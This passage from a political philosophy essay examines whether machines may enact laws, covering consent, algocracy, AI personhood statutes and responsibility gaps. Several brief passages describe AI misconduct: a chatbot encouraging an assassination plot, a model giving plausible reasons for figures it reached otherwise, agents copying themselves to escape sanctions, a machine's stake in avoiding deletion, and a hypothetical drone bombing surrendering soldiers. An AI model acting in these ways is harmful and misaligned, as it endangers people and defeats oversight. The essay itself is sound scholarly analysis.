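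Defenders can rely on a weaker standard. Risse describes democracy as giving each participant "at least minimal ownership of social endeavors". Voters on the losing side have this ownership because their votes counted equally and the question can come up again. But the revocable version of the bill would seem to preserve it too, since voters who disliked the machine's tyre rule could campaign for its repeal, just as they can campaign against an agency's rule.

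Kant's own test for laws also makes premise 2 harder to defend. In a 1793 essay, he told legislators to pass only laws to which a whole people could have agreed. People could certainly agree to rules that save 1,000 lives at no extra cost, so a machine's laws, or a king's, might pass. But Kant meant this as a standard for rulers who already hold power. He later wrote that legislative authority can belong only to the united will of the people. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking cannot justify it by saying the patient would have agreed.

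Rousseau thought that drafting good laws called for someone of unusual wisdom with no stake in the result, and he noted that Greek cities often gave the job to foreigners. This lawgiver could only propose laws, because enacting them required the people's vote. The life-saving machine would make a fine lawgiver of this kind, but under either version of the bill its rules would bind people before anyone had voted on them, which Rousseau ruled out.

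Ancient Athens offers a more encouraging, though limited, precedent for the machine, because the Athenians let a device settle who would run their affairs and still considered themselves self-governing. Each year, as Risse recounts, the city filled a Council of 500 with fifty men from each of ten tribes, picked at random with the help of the kleroterion, a stone device with rows of slots. But the Athenians had deliberately left that choice to chance, and the men picked made the decisions. The machine in the bill would itself settle questions that people usually argue about, such as how much to slow down traffic for pedestrians' safety.

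A strict reading of the self-government argument rules out both versions of the bill, along with most agency rules. A lenient reading allows the revocable version, at least if the public has debated and chosen the machine's goal. Anyone who wants to forbid the machine but keep the agencies has to explain what is special about agency staff. The explanation can't only be that they are usually fellow citizens. From 2013 the Bank of England, which writes binding rules for British banks, had a Canadian governor, and few people in Britain felt less free as a result. A better explanation may be that people can put objections to an official, who can answer them.

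The argument's premises show at most that something valuable is lost when a machine enacts a law. A strict reader must also show that preserving this freedom is worth 1,000 deaths a year. Under the revocable version, where people could take the power back at any election, the loss is fairly small.

### Reasons that people can assess

A fine or a prison term is easier to accept from someone who will say what it is for. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), builds an argument on this idea. By algocracy he means a system of government in which computer algorithms structure and limit what people can do within it. He doesn't mean that robots have seized power, and people may still supervise the system. His argument has two premises:

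1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses to illustrate the problem. Shops used to store similar items together, so anyone could find a lamp. Amazon's system puts each item wherever there is space, and staff must follow a computer's route to find anything. The purpose is clear and the results are good, but no human could understand the details. He fears that as people adopt one convenient system after another, public rules could become just as hard to understand.

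The obvious objection to premise 1 is that a general explanation should be enough, such as that the machine's rules save lives. Danaher says that respecting citizens as equals also requires letting them examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, though not every technical detail. In work summarised in MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar similarly argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

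Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, thinks that requiring people to understand how a system reaches its decisions asks more of machines than of governments. Politicians rarely follow the calculations behind a new tax system, and they judge it by what economists expect it to achieve. Danaher had already considered this reply. He accepts that people defer to experts now, but sees this as a compromise that we should escape if we can, and one that data-mining could make worse by widening the gap between those who run the systems and everyone else. Sætra also passes over the fact that one economist can check another's calculations and report the mistakes to the public, whereas even experts can't follow the system Sætra imagines.

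Danaher gives several reasons for premise 2. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, learning systems often work in ways that even their programmers cannot interpret, and any one program usually depends on many others. These reasons all concern how a system reaches its result. But people can often assess a rule without knowing how anyone arrived at it, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. If the machine requires side guards on lorries and publishes the crash data, a haulier can examine and dispute the data.

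Some rules would be harder to assess. The machine might require factories to paint their floors in a particular pattern because trial factories that did so had fewer fatal falls, though nobody can say why. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because of trial results without knowing how the drugs work, and a factory owner could likewise ask for the trial results and have a statistician check them. But the results cannot show why the owner should pay for the paint instead of the workers' insurers or the public. Somebody owes the owner a reason for placing the burden there, and an ordinary person should be able to evaluate it.

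The common complaint that learning systems judge people by their resemblance to others has less force against rule-making. It is a serious objection to many automated decisions, such as denying someone parole because similar people have reoffended. But rules always deal with people in general. A 20-mile-an-hour limit outside a school applies to skilled drivers as well as careless ones, and its justification is statistical even when a human council sets it.

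In a more recent reply to Danaher, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of rulers' duties and the public's rights. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. The standards for judging human rulers therefore apply to algorithms with less force, and critics need some other basis for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate. Volkov may be right about algorithms, but legislators do have duties to the public, and they would still have them after passing a bill that lets an algorithm make the rules. If a minister wrongs people by hiding the reasons for a rule that binds them, legislators seem to wrong them in much the same way by installing an algorithm that can give no reasons.

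The public-reasons argument excludes different rules than the arguments of Locke and Rousseau do. It excludes any rule that nobody can justify in terms the public can assess, even under the revocable version of the bill. The power to repeal a rule is a poor substitute for a reason, since voters who do not understand a rule cannot tell whether to repeal it. But the argument would allow the machine to enact the side-guard rule, and it would count against a human regulator who kept the grounds for a rule secret. It therefore supports the authority claim only to the extent that machines are worse than people at giving reasons. Language models can now supply a page of reasons for every rule, so the difficulty is increasingly in telling whether those reasons are good.

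### The case for letting the machine decide

Sætra's defence of rule by AI turns the burden of proof around. It starts from what politics is for:

1. Policies should be judged by a society's fundamental moral values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
2. A society should implement the policies that are best by that standard.
3. In some areas of science, engineering and economics, AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies.
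4. So AI should have the power to find and enact policies in those areas.

Sætra tests the argument on a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. A society gives the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies that reliably beat those of human experts, though nobody can work out how. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 could do this, and he made the argument conditional on AI that could. As a small sign of what might be possible, he cites the AI Economist, a simulation in which a learning system designed taxes that raised productivity while reducing inequality.

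The 1,000 lives are enough to make this case only because the example assumes that the machine in the bill matches the legislature's rules on cost and freedom, which makes its advantage a pure gain. A real legislature could save many lives by limiting every car to 20 miles an hour, but it doesn't, because voters also want to get to work. Real machines would come with no guarantee of matching the legislature's rules in this way, and somebody has to decide what counts as a loss. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too, so he wants people to keep control of society's values and direction, perhaps through a council that gives the AI its goals.

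Premise 2 is more doubtful than it looks because it assumes that if a policy is best, it is right to impose it, without asking who may do so. A neighbour who would invest your savings better than you do is still not entitled to take them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without drawing on political philosophers' work on it. Defenders of such systems may make a similar mistake if they treat good results as proof of a right to rule. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* assumes instead that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and concludes that handing certain forms of decision-making to AI would damage legitimacy.

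Still, Danaher thinks outcomes matter as well as procedure. He points out that someone who cared only about outcomes could justify abusing witnesses to get accurate testimony, while someone who cared only about procedure could justify a respectful process that plainly leads to disaster. On that view, the people who would die under the legislature's rules if the machine were refused deserve as much attention as the voters who want to keep control of the process.

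Sætra also denies that people would lose their role in politics. He suggests that more people could follow public debate and join in if it dealt only with fundamental values. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which the people affected by a food donation service helped design the algorithm that allocated its deliveries. The service became more efficient, and participants thought its results were fairer. But food deliveries serve a fairly narrow purpose. It is harder to believe that a country could state its values fully enough to leave the rest to calculation, because most people find out how they weigh safety against convenience only when they face a specific proposal, such as closing their street to cars.

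Opinions differ on how well algorithms could govern in practice. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that agencies using machine learning responsibly might do better than today's agencies on both expertise and democratic accountability. Innerarity (2025), in *Governance of Algorithms*, doubts that algorithms could take over the whole political process and be either as efficient as people sometimes promise or as legitimate as they would need to be. The two views are fairly close, because Coglianese is writing about agencies that work under elected lawmakers.

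Sætra's conditions include backup systems and a way for people to intervene, so his argument supports at most the revocable version of the bill. But the machine's success could make that version hard to revoke. After ten years, a legislature that wanted to switch it off would have to explain why it was accepting 1,000 more deaths a year, and it might have nobody left who knew how to write a brake standard. It would still have the legal power to repeal, but no politician would dare to use it. To remain able to revoke the machine's rules, people would have to keep writing some of their own and accept some of those 1,000 deaths. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra himself concludes that those who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it.

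### A say for AI systems

Another challenge to the authority claim does not depend on machines being good at making rules. Democrats often hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which is why it was wrong to exclude women from voting whether or not their votes would have improved the laws. Some AI systems might have a similar complaint:

1. Everyone whose interests a rule affects should have a say in it.
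2. Some AI systems have interests, or will come to have them.
3. Rules for new technologies affect those interests.
4. So those AI systems should have a say in the rules.

Premise 3 is easy to grant if premise 2 is true. A rule that required companies to delete old models would matter a good deal to a model that had an interest in continuing to exist. Premise 2 is much harder to establish. An AI system has interests only if things can go well or badly for it. A thermostat has a target temperature, but a cold room is neither good nor bad for the thermostat. An AI system's skill at writing road safety rules would not show that it has interests.

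Premise 1 needs qualifying. Tourists, small children and people not yet born all have interests in a country's road rules, but none of them votes on those rules. Many democratic theorists give a say to those the law binds, not to everyone it affects. Ludvig Beckman's *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?* distinguishes three kinds of condition for membership in a democratic people: patiency (being something that others can wrong or benefit), agency (being able to act and decide), and a suitable relation to the community. A small child clearly has patiency but not yet agency, while a capable AI system might turn out to have agency without patiency.

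Having a say can also mean less than having a vote. Parents speak for children, and a legislature could appoint a human guardian to speak for AI systems in the same way. That would respect the systems' interests while leaving the decisions to people. Supporters of inclusion can answer that guardians are appropriate for those who cannot speak for themselves, and that an AI system may be able to. They can point to the nineteenth century, when women who could speak for themselves were often told that their husbands represented them.

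Votes for AI systems would raise a problem that votes for women never did, because anyone with enough computers can run a million copies of a program. If each copy had a vote, whoever paid for the copies could win every election. A legislature could give all the copies of a system a single vote, but it would then have to decide when two systems are different enough to count separately. The companies that make the systems would have a strong incentive to argue that their own should be counted separately.

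Even if all four steps succeeded, they would give AI systems only a share in making the rules. Having interests does not entitle a voter to enact laws alone, so the argument would not justify either version of the bill. It would even weaken the case for the life-saving machine. Coglianese and Lehr thought delegating to a program was safer than delegating to a company because a program has no interests of its own. A machine with a stake in the rules would be more like the company, and the legislature would have good reason to check whether any of its safety rules also protected the machine itself.

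## Whether a machine can answer for a rule

The arguments so far for keeping rule-making in human hands have appealed to consent, self-government and reasons. The IBM training page appeals to accountability instead. Applied to rules, its argument goes:

1. If people cannot hold something accountable, it must not decide what the rules are.
2. People cannot hold machines accountable.
3. So machines must not decide what the rules are.

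If this argument works, it rules out even the revocable version of the bill, because being able to repeal a machine's rule does not make the machine accountable for it.

Holding someone accountable involves asking for reasons, assigning blame and imposing a sanction. Suppose the harbour board's software raises the speed limit from 8 knots to 12 one evening. A cargo ship keeps to the new limit, but its wash capsizes a rowing boat and a rower drowns. Her brother wants to know why the limit went up. He also wants whoever was at fault to take the blame, and some consequence, such as a payment or a dismissal. An official who had set the limit could give reasons, deserve blame and bear a sanction. Software might be able to do only some of these.

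### Giving reasons

The board can find out a good deal about what its software did. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to fit autonomous systems with an "ethical black box", which would record sensor readings and internal states much as a flight recorder does. The harbour's log might show that visibility was good, that the channel was empty of ships, and that no sensor could detect a rowing boat. But a log can explain an event without showing that anyone had reasons for it, as a weather station's log can explain a storm. The brother is asking what someone took to justify the higher limit.

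List borrows the word "conversable" from the philosopher Philip Pettit for things that we can challenge with reasons and that can justify themselves in reply. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, denies that software is like this. She argues that if a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy groceries, it is only following an instruction, and the stranger's sore arms are not a reason for it to help. She adds that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it.

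That last point no longer describes machines' behaviour well. If someone tells a language model that rowers train in the channel on summer evenings, it will usually lower its proposed limit and explain why. But Véliz's argument does not depend on how machines behave. A moral zombie, the imaginary creature in her title, acts exactly like a person but feels nothing. If it is standing on someone's foot and that person says it hurts, it will step off. Véliz doubts that the pain is its reason, since it has no idea what pain is.

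Even if Véliz is right, the brother could benefit from a program that can answer his questions. He could learn which facts it used, and his objection might change the next limit. It would be harder to know whether the reasons it gave him actually led to the 12-knot limit, because a model can write a plausible justification for a number it reached in some other way. Officials do this too, but investigators can question them separately and read their emails.

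### Deserving blame

Véliz's main claim is that nothing can deserve blame unless it is sentient, by which she means able at least to feel pleasure and pain. Her argument is roughly this:

1. To deserve blame, something must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires caring about others and understanding why harm is bad for them.
3. Only something that can feel pleasure and pain can care or understand in this way.
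4. Software feels nothing.
5. So software cannot deserve blame.

Premise 3 does not require experience of every kind of harm. People who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because they know what pain is like. But Véliz thinks the "values" of a system that feels nothing are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer, but this rule would count against vaccinating a child, who might cry at the injection but would be protected from disease.

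She also cites psychopaths, who may be very intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse or sympathy. This is good evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral understanding, but weaker evidence for premise 3, since psychopaths can feel pain. They seem to lack concern for other people. Whether something could have that concern without being able to suffer is a separate question.

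According to List, something is fit to bear responsibility if it can judge its options as right or wrong and act on those judgements, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls which option it takes. These conditions do not include having feelings. He thinks some companies already meet them, because their ethics committees and compliance departments judge what the company may do, and outsiders can dispute the result.

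List's main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to an extent that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have fixed this. He had argued in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that a group's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members, a view that supports holding companies liable, even criminally.

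If a company can deserve blame although it feels nothing, Véliz's first three premises cannot all be true. But a company's judgements come from people who do have feelings. The ferry company's directors could read the inquiry's report, be ashamed, and mean their apology. List answers that the company as a whole must respond to reasons, and that how it does so does not matter. A machine might respond to reasons in a different way.

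List accepts that a company acts only when its members do, whereas people merely cause an AI system to act as it does, somewhat as parents shape a child who later makes independent choices. For List, this means an AI system can be even more autonomous than a company. But it also means there may be nobody inside the system who feels anything, whereas companies have so far always included people who do. The comparison therefore suggests that something can deserve blame without feelings of its own, but not that it can deserve blame when no feeling is involved at all.

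List did not think the AI systems of 2021 deserved blame. He also warned against blaming a machine just because nobody else is at fault, since the same reasoning would let us blame a hurricane. Language models are much better than those systems at applying moral standards to unfamiliar cases. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the whole project of building ethics into machines rests on a mistaken view of what ethics is.

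Véliz's premise 4 could also become false. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even a conscious system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because today's leading systems work like swarms. Véliz's argument is therefore better support for the claim that present machines do not deserve blame than for the claim that machines never can.

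Criminal law reaches the same result more simply, because an AI system is not a legal person and has no guilty mind. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his chatbot companion that his purpose was to assassinate the queen, and the chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) thinks that a human who had written the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

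### Bearing sanctions

Véliz calls punishing a robot "mere staging" because a prison cell takes away nothing the robot values. She is probably right about imprisonment, but some purposes of sanctions do not require anyone to suffer.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, assigning only those that solve a practical problem. They set aside whether an AI system is really a person. A system could be open to sanctions, for example, without having a vote or any claim to be conscious. It would also need an "address", such as an entry in a register, so that courts could find it.

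Maritime law can hold a ship itself liable. If a ship damages a pier and its owner is hiding behind foreign shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the repairs. New Zealand used legal status differently in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person. The river is an ancestor to the local Māori people, and the law gives people duties towards it. Leibo and colleagues think that ownerless AI agents may need a status like the ship's. Their example is a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and harms someone years after its owner has died.

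For agents that do have owners, they suggest a version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could set aside for a slave to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the fund's value. An AI agent could similarly have registered capital or insurance. If the harbour software had such a fund, the rower's brother could claim from it, but the cap would protect the harbour board, as it protected the Roman slave owner. If the fund held $100,000 and the court awarded $2 million, the family could collect only $100,000 unless it could also sue the board.

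A court could also have the software switched off, or order the board to retrain it on data that included rowing boats. A fine is less certain to deter the software, because fines deter only something that has goals and needs money to pursue them. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) mentions a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts, so that the law could hold them accountable. The article calls the idea worth studying but says it is unclear when legal incentives would change a system's behaviour.

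An agent could also escape a sanction by copying itself and getting new credentials, much as some company directors close an indebted firm and open another in its place. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to register before they can trade, and sanctioning anyone who deals with an agent that has lost its registration. This might stop agents from escaping sanctions, but if punishment means giving wrongdoers what they deserve, it would not answer Véliz's objection to punishing machines.

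### Letting someone else answer

Software can bear some sanctions and give at least something like reasons, so the argument from accountability has to rely on blame. Its first premise then becomes that only something that can deserve blame may decide on rules.

School lotteries, which some cities use to allocate places at popular schools, are a problem for this premise. Nobody can blame the lottery for where a child ends up, but many parents accept the result because officials chose the method and will defend it. One could say that the lottery decides nothing and that the officials decided to leave the matter to chance, but the harbour board could say much the same about its software.

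Employers also answer for decisions they did not make. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist at work, the cyclist can usually claim from the employer, even if the employer chose and trained the driver well. List reports a reviewer's suggestion that the law could treat AI systems similarly. The owner would pay if a court found that the system had acted unreasonably while serving the owner's purposes. The system would not need to understand moral reasons. But an employer answers in addition to the driver, who may still deserve blame and lose their licence, whereas the harbour master would answer instead of the software.

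The harbour master can give the brother some of what he wants by paying him and, if the logs are good enough, explaining the limit. But they cannot take the blame in the machine's place, because people deserve blame only for what they themselves did or failed to do, such as switching on a system they knew could not detect rowing boats.

This is a difficulty for List's own proposal that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to bear responsibility or legal representatives take it over in full. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the demand for moral machines is too onerous and that transferring liability to a group needs an independent justification for holding that group responsible. That seems right about blame, since a contract can make the harbour master pay for the drowning without making it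 their fault.

Under a weaker premise, which is easier to defend, something that cannot deserve blame may decide only if people will explain its decisions and pay for the harm. But the argument then no longer supports the authority claim, because it allows machines to make rules as long as people answer for them. This is close to what principle (b) requires for autonomous weapons. Whether the stronger conclusion can be saved depends on how much it matters that nobody is to blame for some deaths, like the one caused by the hospital's dosing program.

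### What "only people" excludes

According to the accountability claim, only people answer for the rules. If "people" means individual human beings, the claim is too strong, because under it a court could not fine the ferry company. It fits rules especially badly, since they usually come from institutions. If a parliament passed a dangerous building code fifty years ago, most of the members who voted for it may be dead, but residents can still expect the state to put things right.

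List holds people responsible for what a company does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation, and he says the same about AI systems. But he sees no reason to expect the responsibility of directors, staff and owners always to add up to the company's, and in the ferry case it did not seem to.

A better reading counts an organisation as people if human beings run it, because someone there can understand a complaint, feel ashamed and change how the organisation works. On this reading, the accountability claim forbids only arrangements in which nobody but a machine answers. It allows a court to arrest a ship, because that is a way to reach the owner's property. It also allows the harbour software to have a compensation fund, if the brother can sue the board for whatever the fund does not cover. It forbids making an ownerless program the only thing he can sue.

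List denies that legal personhood for AI systems would relieve humans of responsibility, since directors remain responsible for their own part in what a company does. That is true in principle, but Véliz worries more that in practice, if a machine can take the blame, people may overlook those who designed, commissioned and audited it, who may then become careless. Company law partly supports her, because limited liability often prevents creditors from claiming a company's debts from its owners. The "nothing else" half of the accountability claim is therefore easier to defend as a policy for keeping people careful than as a permanent truth about machines.

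### The law on machine personhood

In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". According to List, supporters said robots could then carry their own insurance and would have a status like a company's, without human rights or the right to marry. Critics called the idea premature. One of them, Noel Sharkey, said manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines. The status would mainly have given robots a duty to pay, which does not require them to deserve blame, but that duty worried people who thought manufacturers should bear the cost.

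AI Frontiers counts 12 US states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI. Four of those states had enacted one by September 2026.

| State | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 |
| Oklahoma | The House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it was not law by September |
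| Ohio | House Bill 469 is unlikely to pass this year |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington, Wisconsin | Legislators introduced bills, but none was law by September |
| Kentucky | A legislator announced a bill in September |

Tennessee's bill passed the Senate by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported on 9 November that Ohio lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for passing any AI regulation.

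The early laws denying AI legal personhood were hardly about AI. Idaho's also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities, and the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. Washington's bill lists AI with weather and atmospheric gases. These laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no legal rights or duties, but they prevent judges from recognising any.

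Newer bills also make claims about what AI is. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would do so for all purposes under state law. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored the Ohio bill, says that only humans are made in God's image and that AI will never be sentient. Véliz would agree with him about today's software, but a machine that could suffer might meet her conditions, though not his.

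The Regulatory Review's article objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to look at new evidence. It suggests requiring legislators to renew them after ten years. That would help, but the declarations about sentience seem unnecessary because legal status need not depend on sentience. A court can arrest a ship, which feels nothing, and the law can deny personhood to a dog even though it plainly feels pain.

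The sponsors' practical aim is easier to defend. The Oklahoma sponsor wants to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel's bill would confirm that nobody can use AI to avoid criminal liability. But denying personhood to software does not by itself make any human liable. The rower's brother would still have to prove that someone was negligent, or find a law that makes the harbour board pay even if nobody was.

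The four enacted laws also leave open whether software can run a company, as AI Frontiers points out, though the bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from corporate office. Without such a bar, someone might be able to set up a company in which AI agents make every decision. The company would be a legal person that could own property and pay fines, but it might have nobody to understand a complaint. Hoel and Aguirre recommend requiring control by natural persons. The accountability claim needs the same condition, because otherwise a machine could become the only thing that answers for a rule just by registering as a company.

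## The responsibility gap

If software cannot deserve blame, only a person can be to blame for the rower's death, and perhaps no person is. Suppose the manufacturer tested the harbour software properly, the board chose a system with a good safety record, and nobody could have known that the software would raise the limit that evening. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible although nobody meets the conditions. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a gap slightly more broadly, as a mismatch between the responsibility people can attribute and the responsibility that intuitively seems due. If such gaps exist, people may not always answer for the rules, even if nothing else does either.

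### Machines that learn on the job

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. A manual tells the operator what a machine will do, and so passes control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode. Machines that learn disturb this arrangement:

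1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. Some machines learn while they are in use, and so change the rules by which they operate.
3. So at times nobody has enough control over what such a machine does.
4. So at times nobody is justly responsible for the harm it causes.

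Matthias imagines software that runs sixteen lifts in a 90-floor office tower and learns how people move around the building. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should keep idle lifts there, then stop doing so afterwards. Suppose a lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall to the minimum, but cannot predict what a lift will do on a particular morning. Because the software learns by trial and error, the manufacturer could not remove all its errors without stopping it from learning.

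Programmers' control over software decreases as they specify less of its behavior themselves. The programmer of a conventional program wrote every line and can find the faulty one. In a neural network, what the program has learned is spread over a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. In genetic programming, where software generates and selects other programs, no person writes the final code.

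Premise 2 is narrower than the argument needs. A language model whose numbers are fixed before release does not change its own rules in use, but it can still write a clause its developer could not have predicted. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) adds that gaps can arise without any learning, for instance in a bureaucracy that relies on a complicated mix of people and simple programs.

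The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is harder to defend. A manufacturer may know that 97 per cent of its lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. Matthias considers this kind of knowledge in a footnote and dismisses it because a statistic does not rule out errors. But if foreseeing harm to someone, without knowing whom, satisfies the knowledge condition, then people who release a machine with a known error rate, like the makers of the hospital's dosing program, meet more of the requirements for responsibility than Matthias allows.

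Having a person approve everything the machine produces might restore control, but it could also make the machine unnecessary. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for rural areas with no senior pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the program if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. This argument doesn't hold in general, because checking is often quicker than doing the work. An editor can read in an hour a report that took a month to write. But it applies well to the life-saving machine, which would be of little use if legislators had to check every revision.

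Matthias does not want people to give up such machines. He thinks tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simpler programs, and that most citizens would not accept leaving them undone. He concludes that moral practice and the law must change.

### Weapons that choose their targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a stricter conclusion about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. Its software may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead.

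The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the military that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. They also have less control over its choices as it learns from experience, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He accepts that a commanding officer is responsible for a weapon that is merely unreliable, just as officers who fire long-range artillery accept the risk that some shells will land off target and are responsible when they do. But once a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks, the officer's orders no longer determine what it does, and it becomes unfair to punish the officer for it. A court could not punish the aircraft either, because the aircraft cannot suffer.

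Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions in battle, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not understand what they are doing well enough to deserve punishment. He expects machines to remain in this position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow then adds a premise that Matthias does not use, that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that the enemy deserves at least that much respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He allows for the occasional accident but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and concludes that using them would be unethical.

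A similar premise is plausible for rules. Some people will die under almost any speed limit, and a government that sets one seems to owe the victims someone who is responsible for it. But the premise does not clearly require anyone to be blameworthy. When a soldier lawfully kills an enemy in battle, nobody has done wrong, yet an officer can still say who gave the order and why. Most of what Sparrow thinks the relatives are owed is answerability, but he argues against the commander's responsibility on the grounds that punishment would be unfair. It could still be fair to demand an explanation from the commander in that case.

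### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, each of which can occur in rule-making. They think much of the debate goes wrong by treating them as one problem.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from rule-making |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for a harm | The rower drowns, although everyone who built, bought and ran the harbour software took reasonable care. |
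| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | An official cannot tell a colleague why the draft she approved limits delivery robots to 50 kilograms and not 30. |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain themselves to a body that can judge them | A parliamentary committee asks why a tenancy rule exempts some landlords. The answer lies in software that a contractor refuses to disclose. |
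| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to carry it out | Engineers make a drafting tool fast and accurate, and it never occurs to them to check whom its standard clauses hurt. |

Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with culpability, but the other gaps have different causes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the public accountability gap partly to a shift of power inside government. Officials who dealt with citizens face to face used to have a good deal of discretion. As agencies introduced software, much of it passed to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and whom the public rarely sees. Data also pass through so many organisations that a citizen who finds a mistake may not know where to complain.

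The active responsibility gap comes in two forms. Some people do not realise they have a duty, like a manager who believes users' privacy is somebody else's job. Others know their duty but lack the training or the resolve to carry it out, like soldiers who know the laws of war but give in to pressure to use a new weapon illegally.

A remedy for one of these gaps may do nothing for another. The agency could require its officials to choose the weight limit themselves and record why, and parliament could make disclosure a condition of government contracts. Those measures would close the two accountability gaps in the table, but there would still be no one who deserves blame for the drowning. One can also deny that there is a culpability gap but accept gaps in accountability and active responsibility, as Khomkhunsorn (2025) does in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*.

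In rulemaking, active responsibility probably deserves more attention than it gets. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the debate focuses on who did something and is liable for it, to some extent on the duty to justify one's actions, and less on the duty of care. But a drafting tool that nobody feels obliged to check can affect hundreds of rules before anyone is hurt and looks for someone to blame.

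### The choice to use the machine

Most critics of Matthias and Sparrow focus on culpability. One objection to premise 1 is that people control whether to use a learning machine, even if they may lack control over what it does.

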